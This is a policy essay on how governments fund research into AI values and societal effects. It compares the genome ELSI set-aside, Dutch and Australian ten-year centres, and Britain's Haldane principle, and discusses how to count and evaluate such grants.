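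The White House set out its priorities in *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. The plan calls for research into new AI methods, better scientific datasets and ways of testing AI systems. It also supports technical safety research, including work on interpretability (how a system arrives at its answers) and on keeping systems under control. It includes some societal research too, asking federal agencies to study how AI affects jobs. The plan provides no funding for these recommendations, so agencies have to find the money in their budgets.

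The plan is less supportive of research on other societal questions. It calls for NIST, the federal standards agency, to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its guidance on AI risks. Researchers studying whether AI deceives voters may therefore have to describe their projects in other words, although those studying whether it puts people out of work have some official support.

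Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" the same day the White House published the plan. The order requires agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. It applies to government purchases, not research funding, so it does not ban any research. But it does take a position on what an AI system ought to value, which is a normative question.

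The answer needs much more work before a welfare office can use it. If a claimant asks a benefits chatbot whether a recent cut to her payments was fair, the chatbot could decline to answer, give the government's reasons, or present the arguments on both sides. Supporters and opponents of the cut may disagree about which response is neutral. A philosopher could help the office decide what neutrality requires, and a psychologist could test whether claimants with different politics trust the result. But the psychologist would normally have applied to SBE for funding.

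## Protecting the research from the government that pays for it

In 2025 the Trump administration took a position on what AI systems should value and ended research grants whose subjects it disliked. One could conclude that governments should stay out of research on values, or that they should fund it under rules that limit their own power. Governments have tried at least three such rules: reserving a fixed share of a science budget, committing money to a research centre for up to ten years, and letting other researchers choose the projects.

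### Whether a state should fund research on values

A government can steer research without telling anyone what to conclude. An official can write a research question that assumes the answer, or refuse to renew a grant, and other researchers will notice. Officials can also target viewpoints directly. In the University of California case, the researchers' lawyers say agencies searched their own grants for viewpoints to suppress, according to the *NIH Vigils Newsletter 7/26/26* (2026) from 27 UNIHTED, which campaigns against the cuts.

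A second objection would apply even if every official were scrupulous. Many liberal philosophers think a state should be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life, because it taxes all of them and they reasonably disagree. Suppose one citizen believes that people in trouble should turn to their families before the state, and another believes that everyone should be able to live without depending on their family. If a publicly funded team concludes that a benefits chatbot should promote independence, the first citizen's taxes have helped pay for an argument against her own way of life.

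One reply is that paying for an inquiry differs from endorsing its result. A public university can employ a socialist and a libertarian in the same department without the state agreeing with either. The state takes a side only when a welfare office builds the team's conclusion into its chatbot, and the office has to justify that decision separately. This reply is convincing when researchers are free to reach any answer, but weaker when the funder writes part of the answer into the call for proposals, as the European Commission did when it required projects on generative AI to strengthen artists' control over their work. A funder that wanted to stay neutral could pay rival teams to defend different answers.

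Another reply is that elected governments answer to voters and companies do not. A benefits claimant who dislikes the government's chatbot cannot switch to a competitor, but she can vote against the minister responsible for it. Her vote has little effect on a research grant, though, because elections depend on many larger issues and claimants may be an unpopular minority. A government that wants to cancel research can also use this argument, by saying that voters chose its priorities. Accountability to voters is a good reason to let ministers set a research budget, but not to let them choose the findings.

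Withholding money also favours some values. If nobody studies whom the chatbot should serve, the department and the company that trained the model will still decide. A supporter of neutrality can answer that a state is less responsible for what it leaves alone than for what it pays for. That answer is somewhat persuasive for a private company's product, but much less so for a chatbot that the state runs, because the state must give it some instructions.

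These replies make a reasonable case for public funding, especially where governments use AI themselves. They do not stop a minister from abusing it.

### A fixed share of the genome budget

The best-known fixed share of a research budget set aside for ethics began with the Human Genome Project, the international effort to map and sequence human DNA between 1990 and 2003. The planners knew that earlier ideas about heredity had been used to justify forced sterilisation in America and the Holocaust in Europe. In October 1988 James Watson, who led the project at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), announced that part of its budget would pay for research on the project's effects on society. The resulting programme studies ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI).

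*Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) reports that ELSI research at first received 3% of the budget of the NIH's genome centre, and that the share rose to 5% in 1991. The Department of Energy, the other main American funder of the Human Genome Project, gave 3% of its own genome budget to ELSI research after Senator Al Gore criticised it for reserving nothing.

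Congress put the NIH share into law in 1993. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, the genome centre, now the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), must make available "not less than 5 percent" of the money for its general purpose. This minimum is for work on "ethical and legal issues", including patents, but social issues are not listed. If the director certifies to Congress that too few ethics proposals meet the required standards, the minimum does not apply that year. A director hostile to this work could therefore discourage applicants and then use the shortage of proposals to avoid the minimum.

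How an agency calculates the percentage matters too. NHGRI applies its 5% to its extramural budget, the part that goes to outside researchers. Between 2018 and 2021 it spent 5.1% to 5.4% of that budget on ELSI, so in practice it spent little more than the legal minimum. The programme grew from $1.57 million in 1990 to $23.53 million in 2023, according to NHGRI's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024). In 2023, 71% of the money went to research and training that the applicants had proposed themselves. Researchers could thus count on funding for the subject every year and still choose their own questions.

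### What the genome programme produced

NHGRI counts over 600 projects in 35 years. Some of the early work reached legislators quickly. A task force on genetic information and insurance sent its recommendations to the White House group planning President Clinton's health care reform, and his 1993 bill included them. The bill failed, but a 1996 law included a related protection. Insurers could not treat a healthy person's genetic test result as a pre-existing condition, even if it showed that the person was likely to develop a disease.

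Dolan and colleagues also credit ELSI research with contributing to the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 and to better consent forms for people who donate DNA for research. Findings from the programme informed a report that became evidence in a Supreme Court case about patents on human genes. In 2013 the court ruled that companies could not patent genes as they occur in nature.

Laws and court rulings have many causes, and NHGRI says only that the research "contributed momentum" to the 2008 act. Even so, these results are clearer than any the British programmes on responsible AI have shown so far. But the genome programme had far longer. The 2008 act came 18 years after the first grants, and a four-year programme would have closed well before then.

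### Too close to the science

The programme's critics say that it depended on the scientists it was supposed to examine. Lori Andrews, a law professor who chaired its working group, recalled Watson saying that he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". Andrews had fallen out with the genome centre, however, and Watson had argued publicly for the programme. Jean McEwen, who later directed it, said in NHGRI (2014) that it had started "almost as an afterthought".

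The dispute that led Andrews to resign is stronger evidence. In 1996 Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed the group's plan for an anthology on behavioural genetics, the study of how genes influence behaviour. Andrews accused the centre of interfering in the group's budget and public positions. Collins denied stopping the group from expressing opinions but said its autonomy was limited because it was not an independent commission. He and a Department of Energy official then ordered an outside review, and by 1997 the working group had ended. The advisory bodies that followed mostly analysed the grants and suggested priorities.

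Dolan and colleagues suggest that Collins may have wanted to remove a group that was setting its own agenda, or that the review may have moved the group's policy work to committees better placed to do it. Few of those committees were independent of NIH either. In both cases, the 5% guaranteed the money but not the independence of the people advising on how to spend it.

*Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument* describes a related criticism by the philosopher Philip Kitcher. He argued that the programme studied the later effects of genome research when it should have tried to steer the research, and that it could not offer truly independent criticism because it was part of the project. The paper proposes that 5% of funding for research on deliberately altering the climate go to ethics research, but says the ethics research must be independent.

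A fixed share for ethics also does not guarantee much philosophy. A 2000 review found very few philosophical, legal, sociological or economic analyses among the grants, and suggested that the standard NIH grant format might be the reason. It also found too little work on the broad social effects of genetic knowledge. Dolan and colleagues, whose affiliations include an NHGRI-funded centre, suspect that the institute may give low priority to research with no medical use. One advantage of closeness to the science is that ethicists hear about a new technique while scientists are still developing it.

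### What the 5% has protected since 2025

The Trump administration's cuts are a hard test of the law. *Characterization of Research Grant Terminations* (2025) found that NIH terminations affected more than $1.8 billion in funding and reached nearly all of the agency's institutes. By November 2025, the government had frozen or ended nearly 2,500 NIH grants, including 120 in genetics and genomics, according to *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight*. These figures don't show how many of the grants were for ELSI research.

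The programme has survived, and in May 2026 NHGRI planned to renew its main call for ELSI research with only minor changes. *Renewal of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) Research* (2026) lists "normative analyses" among the methods NHGRI welcomes. NHGRI also asks for "rigorous and replicable approaches that yield objective findings", which suits a survey better than a moral argument.

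But researchers have trouble finding out what they can still study. In December 2025 NIH told its institutes to check applications against the director's priorities, according to Research!America's *Timeline of Administration Actions* (2026). NHGRI's advisers reported that universities were interpreting the priorities differently, particularly for research on health disparities. NHGRI's *Genomics and Society Working Group Annual Report to Council* (2026) records that they urged the institute to tell researchers that ELSI money was still available. The institute had lost its communications staff and could not update its website.

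The institute's history programme, by contrast, closed in April 2025. Its work on the effects of eugenics and scientific racism on genetics was closely related to ELSI research, but the programme belonged to the communications office, which closed at the same time. A former member of staff described the closure in Contingent Magazine's *The Losses*.

A similar law for NSF's social science directorate, SBE, would have made it illegal for NSF to stop funding social science while Congress was still paying for it. Congress did limit cuts to each directorate, but only in a committee report rather than in law. A fixed share would not have saved individual grants in 2025, because NSF could have cancelled a study of misinformation and met the minimum by funding research on another subject. A 5% share would also halve if Congress halved the agency's budget.

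### Five per cent of Britain's AI money

UKRI's AI framework is worth £1.6 billion over four years. Five per cent of that would be £80 million, an average of £20 million a year. Because UKRI's planned spending on AI rises from £244 million in 2026–27 to £524 million in 2029–30, the share would start at about £12 million and end at about £26 million. The £20 million average would be more than seven times BRAID's yearly budget and, at about $27 million, a little more than NHGRI spent on ELSI research in 2023.

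The law's wording would determine how the £80 million was spent. If it reserved the money for "responsible AI", UKRI could probably count audit tools and training it already planned to fund, and the law might add nothing. The law would have to name normative and societal questions separately, because a combined share could all be spent on surveys. Other governments have reserved similar shares in genomics. The Netherlands earmarked 4% of a €189 million programme in 2001, and some Norwegian programmes have allocated 2% to 5%.

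Parliament would also have to decide who awards the money. Kitcher's criticism is a reason not to give this job to the head of the AI programme, who needs the programme to look successful. The arts and social science councils could run the competitions instead, with AI researchers among the reviewers to catch technical mistakes.

### Ten years for a research centre

Long awards protect researchers by letting them ask for money less often. The Dutch education ministry pays for such awards through its Gravitation programme, which the Dutch Research Council (NWO) runs. Groups from several universities design their own research, and the winners receive money for ten years (University of Amsterdam, 2022). Australia has similar centres of excellence.

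| Centre | Government money | Length | Average per year | Main kind of question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies (Netherlands) | €17.9m | Ten years | €1.8m | Normative |
| AlgoSoc (Netherlands) | €21.3m | Ten years | €2.1m | Normative and societal |
| ADM+S (Australia) | A$31.8m | Seven years | A$4.5m | Societal |

The programme on socially disruptive technologies, which covers synthetic biology and climate technology as well as AI, won its funding in 2019 (Leiden University, 2019). It was the first philosophy project to win a Gravitation award, according to the University of Twente's *Gravitation grant for innovative outlook on the social and ethical challenges*. The journalist Merel Postma noted that the Dutch Gravitation programme had previously favoured more and better technology, but that most of the 2019 awards went to research on using technology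 responsibly. The philosophers had no reserved share of the money and had to persuade the judges of a general science competition that their question was important.

They argue that new technology can upset the concepts people use to judge it, so philosophers must revise those concepts first. An artificial womb, for example, makes it less clear when a child has been born. A benefits chatbot raises a smaller problem of the same kind. "Advice" normally comes from someone who can take the blame if it is wrong, but a claimant who relies on a chatbot may find that nobody takes the blame. Utrecht University's *Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies* summarises the 2023 book in which the group set out its approach. A one-year safety grant would be unlikely to produce this kind of result, because revising a concept takes time and produces an argument rather than a working tool.

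AlgoSoc ("Public Values in the Algorithmic Society") began with a 2022 award to five universities led by Amsterdam. It studies how to protect public values and human rights when software makes or helps to make decisions, according to Utrecht University's *Millions in funding allocated to research into ‘the algorithmic society’*. The researchers concentrate on justice, health and the media. *Public Values in Algorithmic Society AlgoSoc* describes work on the theory of public values, how to turn those values into law, and how automated systems affect people. AlgoSoc's *Public Values in the Algorithmic Society* argues that calls for "human-centric" technology achieve little without an understanding of the institutions that use it. An official who wants a fair chatbot, for example, also needs to know whether caseworkers have time to correct its mistakes.

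The funding is less generous than the totals suggest. Utrecht expected about €3.5 million of AlgoSoc's award, or €350,000 a year, enough for a small team. The main benefit is the award's length, which lets researchers follow a court for years after it adopts a new system and see whether judges begin to rely on it too much.

### The Australian centre

Australia's Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S) relies more on partners. UNSW Sydney (2019) reported that universities and outside organisations, including Google Australia, Volvo and the Australian Red Cross, would add A$39.3 million in money and services to the government's A$31.8 million. Partners provide 55% of the total. That makes the centre less dependent on ministers but gives companies more influence over a centre that studies companies' products.

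The centre studies health, social services, transport and the news media. When the government announced the award, UNSW Sydney gave the "robo-debt" scheme as an example of the automated decisions the centre would examine. The welfare agency had used software to identify people it thought had been overpaid, and the government later abandoned the scheme as unlawful. The government was paying for research on the kind of system it was using itself, and the seven-year award made it harder for the agency to punish the researchers for embarrassing it.

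The centre says in its reports that it has influenced national policy, industry and public debate. ADM+S (2026) stresses the value of "independent evidence" as generative AI spreads. A centre's account of its own influence is weak evidence, particularly when it will soon need new funding. The Australian government could commission an outside assessment before the award ends.

### When a long award ends

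ADM+S has funding until 2027, according to UNSW Sydney's *Automated Decision-Making and Society*. It had secured A$14.4 million of new investment by August 2025, as ADM+S's *2024 Annual Report released* (2025) announced. In November 2026 two of its chief investigators joined a new five-year, government-funded training centre on AI governance, oversight and assurance, according to ADM+S's *Automation and the future of human and planetary health*. Some of the expertise will therefore outlast the award. But the new centre belongs to a scheme for "industrial transformation", and assurance is closer to responsible AI than to studying what automation does to society. Two researchers are too few to show that the whole group will move that way.

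The Dutch awards should last until about 2029 and 2032, and any further funding will depend on politics. In 2025 the Rathenau Institute, a Dutch research body, calculated that government spending on research would fall by 14%, from €9.7 billion in 2024 to €8.4 billion in 2029 (Erasmus Magazine, *Budget cut consequences*, 2025). A later minister reversed some of the cuts and promised NWO an extra €50 million in total up to 2031 (letter on Officiële Bekendmakingen, the government's publications site). But in April 2026 the government decided to end Perspectief, a 20-year-old NWO programme for research with companies, after one last round (Holland High Tech, *Perspectief programme to end*, 2026). Philosophers therefore cannot count on another Gravitation award, since even a programme that industry likes can close.

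A long award would have helped American social scientists when SBE almost stopped making new awards. With one, the Northeastern psychologist who closed most of his laboratory could have continued for years. But length alone would not have helped researchers whose grants NSF cancelled, since Portland State lost its three-year grant after one year. Those researchers would have had a much stronger case if their awards had permitted termination only for misconduct, failure to do the work or lack of money from Congress, because the rule NSF relied on applies only where an award's terms allow it.

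Long awards also disadvantage researchers outside the chosen group. In 2022 the Dutch government committed over €142 million to seven consortia. A young philosopher with a better research question in 2025 could join one of them or look for other funding.

### The Haldane principle

British governments have long accepted that researchers, not ministers, should choose which projects receive public money. This idea is called the Haldane principle, after Richard Haldane, who led a review of government in 1918. Parliament put a version of it into the Higher Education and Research Act 2017. Section 103 defines it as the view that decisions on individual proposals are best made after an evaluation of their quality and likely impact, such as peer review. The science minister must have regard to the principle when giving UKRI money or directions about how to spend it.

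A duty to "have regard" to the principle is weaker than a duty to obey it. The minister must consider it properly, and a court could overturn a decision made without doing so, but a minister with good reasons could sometimes depart from it. The definition also includes likely impact, so a panel could follow the principle and still reject a study of whom a benefits chatbot should serve because no department had promised to use the findings.

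The act still lets ministers decide how much money UKRI receives and direct how UKRI divides it, including between AI and other subjects. UKRI's new budget gives them more influence, and they can favour economic growth over research on fairness without reviewing individual applications.

The act protects the research councils' existence better than American law protects SBE's. It names nine councils, including those for the arts and humanities and for the social sciences. A minister would have to put regulations before Parliament to abolish either, whereas NSF's leaders could announce SBE's closure themselves. But the act does not guarantee any council a budget, so a minister could keep the social science council open and give it very little money.

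The law also doesn't cover all of Britain's government-funded AI research. The duty applies to the money that ministers give UKRI, but not to grants from the AI Security Institute, which is part of a government department. The institute used outside reviewers for its Systemic Safety Grants, but the act did not require it to. Parliament could extend the duty to research grants that departments make directly, with an exception for secret work.

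The Haldane principle would be most useful against the kind of interference that NSF suffered in April 2025, when officials from outside the agency told its staff to end grants. A British minister who ordered UKRI to cancel awards containing the word "misinformation" would be judging individual projects without evaluating their quality. Researchers could ask a court to stop him, but they might lose, because the act refers to decisions on proposals and he could argue that a grant already awarded is no longer a proposal. The duty also would not bind UKRI's own leaders if they cancelled the awards to please him. Or he could wait for the current grants to end and leave the subject out of the next set of priorities, which would leave no proposals for the principle to protect.

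## Whether public money pays for what companies leave out

A fixed share or a ten-year award can protect research money from politicians, but neither guarantees that the research fills a gap. Whether it does depends on three things: coverage (what share of public AI grants pays for normative or societal questions), additionality (how much of that research would not have happened without the grant) and use (whether the people who build AI act on the results).

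### Counting the grants

NSF's online award search is the easiest place to start. A researcher can search by directorate, keyword and date, and get the titles and abstracts of matching awards. UKRI's Gateway to Research and the EU's CORDIS database offer similar searches for British and European grants. None of the three sorts grants by the kind of question they fund.

The best published classification is *Trust Issues*, by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group. Its researchers searched NSF's computing directorate, CISE, for awards made in the 2018 to 2022 financial years, using terms such as "machine learning" and "computer vision". They chose broad terms to miss as few AI grants as possible, accepting that many of the roughly 1,000 results a year would have little to do with AI. They then drew 100 abstracts at random from each year, read all 500, set aside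 the irrelevant ones and sorted the rest by main purpose.

They estimated that 10% to 15% of the directorate's AI money went to projects mainly about "trustworthy AI". Work on making systems robust received about 6%, and fairness and interpretability about 2% each. Privacy's share rose from under 1% in 2018 to 5% or 6% in 2022. Including projects with trustworthiness as a secondary focus raised the total to about 18%. The rest paid for making AI more capable or for applying it in other fields, such as climate science.

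FAS had no category for normative or societal questions. It defined fairness as making models less biased, which is mostly responsible AI, so it might have classified a study of whom a benefits chatbot should serve as fairness research or as irrelevant. It could have counted a study of how chatbots affect caseworkers as an application of AI. The sample is also too small to measure anything rare. If one grant in 200 addressed a normative question, a random sample of 100 would include none about 61% of the time. The period studied ends in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

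Reading grant abstracts gives a better estimate of this funding than adding up the programmes named for it. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) put the National Science Foundation's dedicated programmes on trustworthy AI at about $20 million a year, or 2.5% of its nearly $800 million for AI. When FAS read abstracts, it found four to six times that share, although it looked only at the computing directorate. Most of the relevant grants had evidently come from programmes not dedicated to trustworthy AI.

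### Why keyword counts mislead

Reading is slow, so many counts rely on keywords or automatic labels. The European Research Council (ERC) looked for AI projects among 14,829 of its grants by searching their titles, abstracts and keywords, and got about 1,453 matches, according to ERC's *Foresight* (2023). Staff added some projects the search had missed, checked the list and ended up with 1,046, so they must have removed at least 407 of the original matches, or 28%.

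The corrected list still mixes research about AI with research that uses it. In an ERC survey of the grant holders, 29% of respondents worked in the social sciences and humanities. Many of them used AI as a tool, for example to read handwriting, classify musical compositions or find hidden advertising online. Counting every humanities project on the list as a study of AI's effects on society would therefore badly overcount such studies. ERC's *Frontier research for Artificial Intelligence* reports that the listed projects are worth about €2 billion and make up about 7% of all projects the ERC has funded, but it does not give a share for societal questions.

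Searching for words such as "ethical" or "society" causes a different problem, because funders reward applicants for using them. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that the criteria at NSF, UKRI and the EU's Horizon 2020 programme focus on benefits, so applicants have little incentive to discuss harms. It cites a form that explicitly asked about environmental, health and societal risks. No applicant discussed future effects on society, and most wrote about relatively minor matters such as laboratory safety.

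The meaning of a word count can also change over time. *LLM Signals in Funded Grants* (Naser, 2026) tests whether AI writing tools have changed the wording of successful proposals, using 221,425 abstracts from NSF, NIH and UKRI. Earlier studies had found such a change in journal abstracts and peer reviews. If researchers now use chatbots to polish their proposals, and chatbots use the word "responsible" more often than researchers do, the word could become more common without any change in what researchers study.

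CORDIS also adds its own labels. According to its *Semi-Automatic Project Classification*, it uses software to assign each project up to five scientific fields based on the project's title, objectives and reports. People check only some of the results, and CORDIS does not guarantee their accuracy. A green badge marks the checked projects, so a researcher could at least compare them with the unchecked ones.

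In *Putting money where your mouth is?*, Warso and Baumgartner (2025) combined these labels with the projects' own keywords to analyse €36.8 billion of Horizon Europe funding. They had to stop their program from finding "AI" inside "container", and they dropped "ecosystem" because it can mean a group of software products or a forest. Their category totals overlap, so a €4 million facial recognition project that falls under AI, trust and law enforcement would add €12 million to the sum of the three. They found that more than half of the money in their "trust" category went to projects that also involved AI. This finding does not show whether the projects studied when people should trust a system or only how to make people trust it.

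The funding figures in Gateway to Research, the British database, have gaps. The Open Data Institute used it to find projects about data that the Economic and Social Research Council and Innovate UK had funded over a decade. It found 131 projects worth £245 million, but the database listed ten of them at £0. About £75 million had gone to Digital Catapult, apparently to run the whole centre. Regranting bodies such as RAi UK create the same difficulty, because one large award to a university can hide dozens of smaller projects on different questions.

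The choice of measure matters even when the data are good. Science|Business' *Social sciences are represented in only a third of all Horizon Europe* used CORDIS labels and found that social sciences and humanities featured in about 33% of projects. ERA Portal Austria reported that these disciplines supplied 22% of partners in projects from the first three years. For the same period, BayFOR's *Integration of the Social Sciences and Humanities in Horizon Europe* reported 14% in the cluster for digital technology, industry and space. The EASSH alliance counted journal articles and got 7.5%. All four figures measure which disciplines took part, but a project can include a philosopher without funding work on a philosophical question.

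*Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025) is about the growing separation between research on AI's place in society and the disciplines that traditionally study society. If computer scientists now do more of this research by themselves, counting sociologists will understate how much of it is done.

### A rough ratio for Britain

Published British totals for "responsible AI" funding depend heavily on what is given that label. In 2024 UKRI described its AI investments as a £1 billion portfolio. Among programmes with that label, RAi UK had £35 million and BRAID has £15.9 million.

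| What counts | Amount | Share of £1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in RAi UK and BRAID | £50.9m | 5.1% |
| Only the policing, productivity and public-voice projects | £4.9m | 0.5% |
| Only the productivity and public-voice projects | £1.4m | 0.14% |
| One BRAID fellowship on "radical ethics", at the average cost | £0.14m | 0.014% |

The figure in the top row is 36 times the third and more than 360 times the last. Both 5% and a seventh of 1% are accurate, so an official could cite the first to show that Britain takes these questions seriously, and a critic could cite the second to argue that it doesn't.

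The figures in the lower rows are probably too low, because they leave out ordinary research council grants, philosophers' work funded by block grants, and most of BRAID, which has awarded 25 fellowships and funded seven British-American projects on AI's ethical, legal and societal implications. The top row is too high as a measure of normative and societal research, because it includes audit software and the banana scanner. UKRI's *Bridging responsible AI divides (BRAID)* defines responsible AI as developing and using AI in ways that "address ethical concerns and minimise the risk of negative consequences", a definition that almost any well-run AI project would fit. The denominator is also uncertain, because UKRI said these programmes "complement" the £1 billion and may not have included them in that total. Including them would lower the 5.1% only to 4.8%.

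Lists of individual projects give a better idea of normative research than these totals. None of the 37 ReDDDoT projects has a plainly normative title, and only one of the AI Security Institute's 20 Systemic Safety Grants does, although both programmes set out to fund responsible or safe AI. Some of the other 56 projects probably include normative work that is not evident from their titles.

A proper count would not take long. At five minutes each, one person could read 500 abstracts in about 42 hours. Two people could classify them separately, compare their answers and publish a range where they disagreed. Reading every award in the most likely programmes would be a better way to find rare normative grants than drawing a random sample from all programmes.

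### What would have happened without the grant

Additionality is the research done with a grant minus the research that would have been done without it. Economists can observe only the first, so they look for a comparison group, such as applicants who narrowly missed a grant. Suppose winners write ten papers each on average and those applicants write eight. The grant then seems to have produced two papers per winner, although the funder's report will probably list all ten.

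Jacob and Lefgren (2011) made this kind of comparison in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, using applications to the NIH. A standard grant was worth about $1.7 million but led to only about one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. The economists' explanation was that rejected applicants often found other funding.

Other studies have looked at whether public money displaces private spending. *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (David, Hall and Toole, 2000) reviewed earlier studies and found displacement in about a third of them. Later work with better comparisons has been more encouraging. *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (Azoulay and colleagues, 2019) estimated that an extra $10 million of NIH funding led companies to take out 2.7 more patents. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti,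 Steinwender and Van Reenen) used changes in defence budgets and found that a 10% rise in government-funded research raised private research spending by roughly 5%.

These results apply well to AI auditing. A publicly funded study that shows how to test a chatbot for bias could lead companies to develop and sell better tests, much as medical research leads them to develop drugs. The results apply poorly to normative research because a company can't patent the conclusion that a chatbot should put claimants first, so publicly funding a good argument for it is unlikely to attract private investment. That is no reason to withhold a grant, since there is also little private spending on such arguments for the grant to displace.

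The NIH result is more relevant to philosophers. A philosopher with a permanent post and a light teaching load might write about the benefits chatbot even without a grant. The grant may only let her finish a year earlier or hire an assistant. A sociologist who wants to follow 500 claimants through their appeals needs interviewers, travel money and access to records, and the study may not happen without a grant. So a pound of public money may add more research when it pays for a societal question, even though companies neglect normative questions more. Young philosophers without permanent posts are an exception, because they may leave research if they don't get a grant.

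The American cuts could be used to test this by comparing researchers who lost a grant in 2025 with similar researchers who kept theirs, and seeing which projects survived. Private money did not replace public money for the psychologist at Northeastern who closed most of his laboratory, for example. Philosophers may have continued their projects more often, since they had smaller operations to keep running.

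British funders rarely investigate additionality for grants of the usual size. The National Audit Office's *UK Research and Innovation* (2025) reports that UKRI routinely commissions evaluations only for projects or programmes worth more than £20 million, and for some others, such as especially novel ones. Its average competitive grant is about £500,000. RAi UK is above the threshold, but BRAID, at £15.9 million, is below it. Evaluating every small grant would be wasteful, but UKRI could evaluate BRAID and RAi UK together because they have similar aims and share many partners.

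### What companies already do

Additionality also depends on what companies do without public money, and they do far more than they did ten years ago. *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) urged American agencies to fund research on ethics, policy and safety. It argued that hardly anyone was doing this work apart from a few far-sighted firms and policy institutes and a small number of projects with public money, which was a good description at the time.

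Since then, leading developers have published rules for their models. Anthropic's "constitution" and OpenAI's "Model Spec" both deal with normative questions, such as what a model should do when the company that deploys it and the person using it want different things. This resembles the conflict between a welfare department and a claimant. The documents give researchers something specific to criticise. But a company that writes its own rules decides how much weight to give its customers, and it need not publish the arguments it rejected.

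Companies have also consulted the public. In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. In 2025 it surveyed more than 1,000 people about its Model Spec and changed parts of the document in response. These exercises mostly address the epistemic side of alignment. OpenAI decided which of the public's disagreements with the Model Spec justified a change.

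On societal questions, companies have data that academics lack. Anthropic's Economic Index studies which work tasks people use Claude for, and OpenAI has worked with outside economists on a large study of how people use ChatGPT. A university could hardly repeat either study without the company's help. But the conversations don't show either company whether, for example, a claimant who asked about an appeal won it. Public money therefore adds most where it pays researchers to study what happens to people after they use a chatbot.

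### Who paid for leading work on AI values

Six well-known works give a rough idea of who funds research on AI's values. One is Gabriel's paper on values and alignment. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad and colleagues, 2018) collected 40 million decisions from people around the world about whom a self-driving car should save in a crash. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk and colleagues, 2024) records what 1,500 people from 75 countries thought of answers from 21 language models. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) sets out ways for a system to reflect disagreement. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang and colleagues asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result. For *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), Tessler and colleagues trained a model to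 write statements that people with opposing views could accept.

| Work | Who paid or employed the researchers | Use in a developer's product |
|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues | A fund set up by foundations and donors; French public research money | No clear example |
| Gabriel | DeepMind | No clear example |
| Kirk and colleagues | Meta, Microsoft, Open Philanthropy, NSF and a British research council | No clear example |
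| Sorensen and colleagues | Mainly universities and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI | No clear example |
| Huang and colleagues | Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project | Anthropic added a principle to Claude's constitution |
| Tessler and colleagues | Google DeepMind | No clear example |

Government grants and private money both helped pay for the Moral Machine and PRISM. This kind of table can easily miss public support. Sorensen was at the University of Washington, a state university, and a British research council supported Kirk's doctorate rather than the dataset itself. Companies paid for or employed researchers on four of the six works, so they do not ignore research on values.

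In the only clear case of a developer using this kind of research, the developer had taken part in it. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from the public exercise. Its staff had helped design the exercise, so they knew what it had found and how to build that into training. Similarly, OpenAI changed its Model Spec in response to a survey it had run itself.

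Six hand-picked works cannot prove that developers ignore publicly funded research. Companies seldom say where an idea came from, and a paper can influence an engineer who never cites it. Researchers also take ideas with them when they join companies. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reports that about 70% of new American PhDs in AI went to industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. If a research council pays for a student's training and a developer then hires her to work on its model's rules, public money has affected the product, though the effect won't appear in any list of research results.

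### Research that finishes late

A grant can outlast the systems it was meant to study. RAi UK's keystone projects can run for 47 months. A project of that length that began when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 would run until October 2026, and OpenAI replaced the model behind ChatGPT several times in that period. Applicants also have to wait for a funding decision. Those applying under the EU's topic on artists and generative AI will hear the result 14 months after the Commission published the topic.

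The delay matters most for measurements of particular systems. PRISM's participants rated models that were available in late 2023, and their ratings can't show whether a chatbot released in 2026 is any better. Their views on how they want AI to behave should stay useful for longer, and the arguments in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* for longer still. If a claimant asks whether a cut in her benefits was fair, a chatbot could set out the range of reasonable views, answer from a perspective she has chosen, or give answers in proportion to how many people hold each view. A welfare office would have to choose among these options whichever model it used.

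Slow funding is therefore a weaker objection to normative research than to societal research. Funders could reduce the problem for societal research by paying for methods that others can rerun, such as the test of 45 food stamp questions for caseworkers, and by reserving money to rerun them on newer models.

### Models that academics can't study

Academics also have much less computing power than companies. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that industry built 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. An academic who wants to test whether different values would change a model's behavior may only be able to use a small model, and the result may not hold for a large one.

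Researchers on societal questions seem to get less help than others. In the ERC's survey, 57% of life scientists said their institution supported researchers who use AI, compared with 42% of researchers in the social sciences and humanities. The help respondents mentioned included training, ethical guidance and computing. The gap could be larger in practice, because the ERC surveyed only winners of competitive grants who already worked with AI or studied it, and only 29% of them replied.

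Access to computing matters less for purely normative questions. A philosopher can argue about whose interests a chatbot should put first without it. She needs it to show that a developer could build her answer into a system, which funding calls that ask for "actionable" results expect her to do. The Alignment Project offers its researchers computing from AWS and Anthropic, as Transformer reported at the launch. This helps, but it leaves them dependent on companies in the industry they study. UKRI promises "equitable access" to AI tools, data and infrastructure for researchers across the UK by 2031. Even if it delivers, humanities researchers will still need technical staff to help them use these resources.

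### Findings that nobody has to use

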